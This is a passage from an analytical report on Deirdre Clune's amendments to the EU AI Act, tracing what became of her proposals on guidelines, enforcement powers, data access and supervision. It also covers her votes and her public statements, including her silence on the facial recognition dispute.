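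### Guidelines and deadlines

Amendment 2553 proposed an Article 58a requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, the banned practices, the high-risk uses and the relationship with other EU laws, among other subjects, with particular attention to SMEs and start-ups. Article 96 of the final Act covers much the same subjects, adds the definition of AI, and also requires attention to small companies. This may not be the amendment's doing, because the Council's text of December 2022 also has an Article 58a with nearly the same wording. One side probably borrowed from the other's drafts.

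A right to guidance is of little use if the guidance comes late, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. The technical standards were late too. The three had foreseen part of this problem in Amendment 3009, which would have extended the transition period by the length of any delay in the Commission's request for standards. Amendment 3002 would have lengthened the general period before the Act applied, most likely from 24 months to 48. The figures are uncertain because Parltrack prints the old and new ones run together as "248".

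The Omnibus had a similar result four years later. The rules for the uses on the Act's list now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, 48 months after the Act came into force, instead of 2 August 2027.

The Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of standards, much as in amendment 3009, with a final date as a backstop. Parliament preferred fixed dates, citing "predictability and legal certainty" in its announcement of the vote. The two committees backed the draft by 101 votes to 9, with eight abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The amendments show that the EPP's negotiators already wanted a longer wait in June 2022,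 but the late standards are enough to explain the one that companies got.

With fixed dates, companies know when their duties begin, but for listed uses, people who apply for jobs or loans wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

### Who decides when authorities disagree

The Commission proposed an AI Board that the Commission would chair and that could only give advice. Amendment 2398 made the Board an independent body with "a strong mandate" and its own legal personality, so that it could hire staff and act in its own name. Amendment 2536 also allowed it to bind national authorities when they failed to settle a conflict.

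Amendment 2596 set out the procedure. If a firm in Cork sold its job-screening software in Ireland, Germany and France, the Irish authority would take the lead because the firm had its central administration there. It would have to share what it knew with the German and French authorities, send them a draft decision and take due account of their views. If the Board found that the Irish authority had failed to act, or had clearly misapplied the Act, the German authority could take up the case itself or ask the Board for a binding decision.

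This would give the firm one main regulator and one interpretation of the law, but a slow lead authority could hold up everyone else. The Irish data protection regulator, which leads on many of the largest technology companies under a similar system in the GDPR, has faced that complaint for years. The Board's power to step in was a sensible answer, although it would have applied only after a failure.

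The European Parliament's legal affairs committee took a weaker position in its September 2022 opinion, which Voss had drafted. The opinion kept the Board as an advisory body and asked the Commission to consider an EU agency within three years of the Act's application. Voss had signed the stronger version three months earlier. The opinion was probably weaker because it needed a majority in committee, whereas an amendment needs only its signatories.

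Parliament's 2023 position included an independent EU body with legal personality, called the AI Office, but the office would have mediated disputes rather than decided them. The governments in the Council were less enthusiastic about a new agency. In the final Act, the AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Board is an advisory body of member states' representatives. If one country objects to another's measure against an AI system, the Commission decides. Companies therefore get a binding answer, but from a political institution instead of the independent Board that the amendments proposed.

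### Inspections, data and source code

Amendment 2675 let market surveillance authorities carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely, and obtain samples of a system to reverse-engineer it. Amendment 2662 cut the time limit for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. However, amendment 2653 removed the duty to report malfunctions that breached fundamental rights law without amounting to a serious incident, and amendment 2663 waived the report if another law already required one.

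Several amendments restricted authorities' access to a company's data. The Commission had proposed full access to the data sets used to train and test a system, and to its source code where an authority needed it to assess conformity. Under amendment 2680, an authority could see only the data strictly necessary for its request, and only after it had shown that the documents were not enough. Amendment 2686 let the provider appeal, and amendment 2687 removed access to source code. Amendment 2746 deleted Article 67, which let an authority act against a system that complied with the Act but was still dangerous.

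If the X-ray software began to miss fractures after an update, the authority could have entered the company's office without warning but might have had to wait for an appeal to finish before getting the data that would explain the fault. If the software formally met every requirement, the Act would have given the authority no power to order its withdrawal, though medical device law might have. The amendments went further than was needed to protect trade secrets, because authorities already had to keep what they saw confidential. Protecting those secrets was still a reasonable aim, since a small company may own little else of value.

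The final Act restored most of the powers the Commission had proposed. Authorities can see the data sets to the extent they need. They can also demand source code, but only after tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient, which resembles the step-by-step approach of Amendment 2680. Under Article 82, they can again act against systems that are compliant but dangerous. The general deadline for reporting incidents is again 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and the most serious incidents.

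Amendment 2675 fared best. Parliament's 2023 position repeats it almost word for word, and Article 74 of the Act lets authorities inspect and take samples remotely. This is limited evidence of the amendment's influence, because EU market surveillance law had provided for unannounced inspections and reverse engineering since 2019, and Hahn's liberals had tabled their own amendment to the same part of the text.

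### One authority or many

Amendments 2559 and 2562 would have given each country a single national supervisory authority for AI. Existing regulators would still have led on products such as medical devices, but the AI authority's measures would have bound them on questions under the Act. Amendment 2592, which the voting list marks as identical to one in the legal affairs opinion, would also have barred national authorities from giving advice that contradicted the Board or the Commission. Together, these changes would have made it easier for companies to know which authority to ask and whether they could rely on its advice.

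The Act lets governments divide market surveillance among several authorities, as long as they name a single point of contact. The Omnibus centralises part of this work by making the AI Office the market surveillance authority for the systems that its EU-level sandbox serves. Most small companies will still deal with national authorities.

Ireland, Clune's own country, chose to divide supervision among many regulators. Under the outline of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, which the Irish government published in February 2026, existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields and a new AI Office of Ireland would coordinate them. An Irish maker of X-ray software would answer to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which already regulates medical devices. A company that sold the same image-recognition technology to hospitals, banks and employers could face three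 regulators. The new office would have to keep their interpretations consistent without the binding powers that amendment 2562 would have given it.

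## Public statements and votes, 2022 to 2024

During the negotiations Clune spoke about the Act in committee, in plenary and on the radio, and she explained two of her votes in writing. She mostly presented the law as protection for the public. She said much less about the subjects of her amendments and hardly mentioned small companies.

### The committee debates of 2022

IMCO and LIBE debated the draft report on 11 May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, Clune said that industry and academics found the interpretation of some definitions "complicated" and that this "should be reviewed". Voss went further and wanted the law to focus more on autonomous systems.

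Clune objected on grounds of legal certainty, and within weeks she had signed amendment 906 on the definition of AI. Of her public statements in these years, this one most closely matches her amendments. But she attributed the complaint to others, so it is evidence of whom she was listening to as much as of what she thought.

On 30 June the committees discussed the amendments, hundreds of which Clune had signed. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), list Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, among the speakers for IMCO. Voss, also of the EPP, spoke twice, once for LIBE and once for the legal affairs committee. Clune is not listed as a speaker or an attendee. Little can be concluded from this, because the meeting lasted 59 minutes and only seven of the 14 negotiators from the political groups are on the attendance list. The Greens and The Left also each had one person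 speak for both committees.

### Three votes in favour

Clune voted for the text at each of its three main votes.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Clune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO and LIBE, 11 May 2023 | 83 or 84 | 7 | 12 | For |
| Plenary, 14 June 2023 | 499 | 28 | 93 | For |
| Plenary, 13 March 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 | For |

The European Parliament's *Roll call vote results IMCO-LIBE voting session 11 May 2023* (2023) lists Clune among 83 members in favour. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* puts the number at 84, and a late correction may explain the difference. The plenary totals come from two Agence Europe articles, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* and *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024).

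At least four in five participating members backed the text each time, so a vote in favour does little to distinguish Clune from other members. Irish members also usually voted in favour. In June 2023 all but four of them did, and those four, including Clare Daly and Mick Wallace, abstained, according to Newstalk's *EU Parliament votes in favour of regulating AI* (2023), the page for a radio interview with Clune.

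Members can also add a short written explanation of a vote to Parliament's record. Parltrack's *837 Written explanations of Deirdre CLUNE* includes one for each of the two plenary votes on the Act. In both, Clune wrote that she had voted in favour and had negotiated the Act "on behalf of the EPP Group". She also wrote, in almost identical words each time, that the Act sets harmonised rules, follows a proportionate, risk-based approach and bans practices such as social scoring, predictive policing and biometric categorisation.

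This wording fits neither occasion well. In June 2023 she already wrote of "the adopted Act", although Parliament had only settled its negotiating position. By March 2024 the ban on predictive policing had become narrower, and the final Act forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Clune or her office evidently reused the text without updating it. Most of her other explanations similarly state how she voted and then summarise the law, so they document her votes but give little evidence of her reasons.

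Her list of banned practices also leaves out live facial recognition in public places. In June 2023 the ban on it was the most disputed in the text, and her own group had just tried to weaken it.

### The speech of June 2023

Clune spoke for the EPP in the plenary debate on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote. The verbatim record is the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). She called the Act "ground-breaking" and thought it could become the de facto global approach to regulating AI. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on fairness, transparency and safety. She presented the Act's match with the OECD's definition of AI as a sign of openness to international partners, whereas a year earlier she had complained that definitions were hard to interpret.

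Clune spent longest on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She said the "absolute minimum" was transparency, so that people would know when content was not made by a human. She also wanted developers to share more information about how they had trained their models. Transparency towards the public is her most consistent theme. She had asked for it in the 2021 debate on her own report and returned to it in 2024.

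On innovation, Clune spoke of an "ambitious regime" and said that "our proposals" on sandboxes would help companies develop systems safely. "Our" could mean the EPP's or Parliament's. She did not mention her own sandbox amendments. Parliament had already softened the boldest of them.

Other EPP members made the more critical points. Voss, speaking for the legal affairs committee, found the text too unbalanced and blamed proposals driven by fear. He asked for timely standards, an end to overlaps with other laws, and more exemptions for small companies and start-ups. The amendments he had signed with Clune and Maydell also had these aims. The difference between his speech and Clune's may reflect their speaking slots more than their opinions. Clune had to give the position of a group that was about to vote for the text, while Voss could set out what he still wanted from the trilogues.

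Konečná, from The Left, who spoke after Clune in the debate, objected that the committees' text no longer treated every listed use of AI in hiring, dismissal or education as high-risk. She considered all such uses high-risk. Clune had signed amendment 1436, which contained a looser version of the filter that allowed these exceptions, but Konečná did not name her.

### The dispute over live facial recognition

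Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Police can do it live, by comparing camera images of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people, or later, by searching recordings. The Commission had proposed to ban live use by police in public places, with three exceptions. The committees removed the exceptions and allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a court's permission.

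The EPP opposed the ban, but the committees confirmed it in a separate vote on 11 May 2023 by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. At least 16 EPP members, including Clune, voted for the whole text in the final vote that day, according to the roll call. Only ten committee members voted against the ban, so some EPP members must have abstained or backed it, and the group was less united on the issue than its public position suggested. The totals do not show how Clune voted on the ban.

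In June the EPP tried again with amendments for the plenary vote. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, list three uses that the group wanted to allow:

- searching for missing people;
- preventing a terrorist attack;
- detecting criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, defended the amendments in the debate. He argued that speed matters most when a child disappears, and said that of abducted children who do not survive, 76 percent die within three hours. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* quoted his French colleague Geoffroy Didier, who accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety.

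Members of the other groups objected. Benifei said that such cameras had no proven benefit for public safety and that their inaccuracy hurt women, children and people who are not white. Petar Vitanov, who spoke directly after Clune, argued that criminals would fool the systems while innocent people suffered. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, asked colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their country controlling the cameras. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the same group, wrote that live surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack and that the exceptions would justify using it everywhere (Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* quotes his post).

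Suppose, for example, that a six-year-old disappears at a railway station. Under the EPP's amendment, police could have compared her photo with live images from the station's cameras. The committees' text would have let them search only recordings, and only once there was a serious crime to investigate, so they could not have used the technology if she had simply wandered off.

Lenaers had a good argument here, although his figure covers only children who died and cannot show how many the cameras would have saved. But a city has to install the cameras and software before anyone goes missing, and a rule about when police may search does little to limit how much equipment the city installs. The exception for arrest warrants seems the hardest to defend, because European courts issue thousands of these warrants every year and police would nearly always have somebody to look for.

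The other groups also accused the EPP of breaking an agreement. According to Agence Europe, the amendments came as a surprise because the EPP had already obtained the exception for searching recordings. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens told the EPP to respect the compromise, and Benifei said after the vote, "It's better to respect pacts." The June amendments broke the agreement if the EPP had accepted the exception in return for dropping live use, but not if it had merely lost a vote in committee, since any group may try again in plenary.

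Parliament voted 335 to 235 to keep the ban, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. It also voted 327 to 233 to reject a recital in which the EPP argued that substantial benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. The EPP had only about 178 members, so at least 50 or so of the 233 votes for the recital came from other groups.

Clune did not mention facial recognition in her speech, even though she had the EPP's main speaking slot. Neither the speech nor her explanation of vote records how she voted on her group's amendments. She may have disagreed with them, or she may have left the subject to Lenaers and Didier because policing was outside IMCO's remit. A search found no criticism of her by name, in this dispute or elsewhere, and so no reply from her.

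The EPP eventually got most of what it wanted. According to Parliament's announcement, the December 2023 agreement included "narrow exceptions" for police, subject to a court's prior approval. The final Act allows live identification to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats, and to locate suspects in listed crimes. The governments in the Council had also wanted exceptions, which explains the result better than the EPP's defeated amendments do.

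### The release and the article of March 2024

The search found no statement by Clune from the days after the December agreement. She spoke in the plenary debate of 12 March 2024 (Parltrack's list of her speeches) and discussed the Act on the radio the next day (Newstalk, *MEPs approve new EU artificial intelligence legislation*, 2024). On 14 March, the EPP Group published a statement by her. In the statement's introduction she welcomes "the political agreement", which usually refers to the December deal, so some of the text may predate the release.

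Most of the statement is about protection. "We cannot allow AI to grow in an unrestricted and unfettered manner", Clune said, and she gave examples:

- Companies that develop large language models and generative AI would have to follow transparency rules if they wanted to keep operating in the EU.
- Chatbots and software that can make deepfakes would have to show clearly that AI had generated their content.
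- The indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases would be illegal.
- Companies would be accountable for the AI they develop.

Clune named innovation as one of the Act's aims, along with protecting users and encouraging the uptake of trustworthy AI, but she did not describe any measure in the Act that would help companies innovate. She ended by calling on European leaders to promote productive uses of AI in education, healthcare and tackling climate change.

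Clune's *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2024) focused more on innovation. It appeared in the Irish Times on 19 March as an advertising feature, which the newspaper defines as one "created, supplied and paid for by a commercial client". BreakingNews.ie also ran it as an advertising feature, and the Irish Examiner and the Echo, a Cork newspaper, ran it as sponsored content. Its wide circulation therefore does not show that Irish editors were interested in her work on the Act, and no journalist questioned her claims.

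In the article, Clune said the next task was to set a "gold standard" for regulation while giving Europe a technological advantage, which she called a "fine balancing act". She wanted closer ties with industry, universities and "up-and-coming innovators", and investment in public digital infrastructure. She wrote that the Act would bring more innovation, competition and certainty. The only companies she named were Google, Microsoft and Meta, as examples of leading firms that accept the need for regulation, a surprising choice given how much her amendments had asked for on behalf of small companies.

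The release and the article share several sentences, including those on unfettered growth and the Act's aims. Either Clune, her staff or the group's press office had prepared a common text. Political groups often draft such statements for their members, so the wording is weak evidence of her personal views, though it is better evidence of what she was willing to tell Irish voters under her own name.

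Clune's release contains very little about the bargaining. She was defending a finished compromise that she had voted for, and she had no reason to tell readers what she had given up to get it. In 2022 she had signed amendments to limit sandbox participants' liability and to end authorities' access to source code, but someone who read only the release might take her for one of the stricter negotiators. She may have changed her mind, especially after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it is at least as likely that she chose to mention the parts of the law that voters would welcome.

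### The four subjects in public

The table compares the main subjects of her amendments with her speech and the two texts of March 2024.

| Subject | Speech, June 2023 | EPP release, March 2024 | Article, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Up-and-coming innovators" |
| Sandboxes | Praised, without details | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Market surveillance | A "regulatory oversight body" | Company accountability, in general terms | Not mentioned |
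| Legal certainty | OECD definition; "public trust and certainty" | Not mentioned | "Certainty" as a benefit |

Her two explanations of vote on the Act mention none of the four subjects, apart from a reference to harmonised rules. Clune gave some public support to sandboxes and legal certainty, while help for small companies and the powers of market surveillance authorities appear almost only in the amendments. Inspections and access to data sets are hard to explain in a two-minute speech, but small companies are a popular cause and easy to mention, as Tudorache, Voss and Złotowski all did in the June debate. Clune's public statements don't show that small companies were her priority in the negotiations, though her silence doesn't prove a lack of interest.

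She did use such arguments about other laws. In Parltrack's collection, she supported new rules on construction products partly because they addressed problems in market surveillance. In spring 2024 she voted against a report on enforcing the GDPR across borders because she feared it would create legal uncertainty and weaken the "one-stop-shop model", the GDPR's counterpart to the lead-authority system in amendment 2596. Her vote makes it more likely that she agreed with that amendment rather than merely signed it, although the system also suits Ireland, whose regulator often takes the lead.
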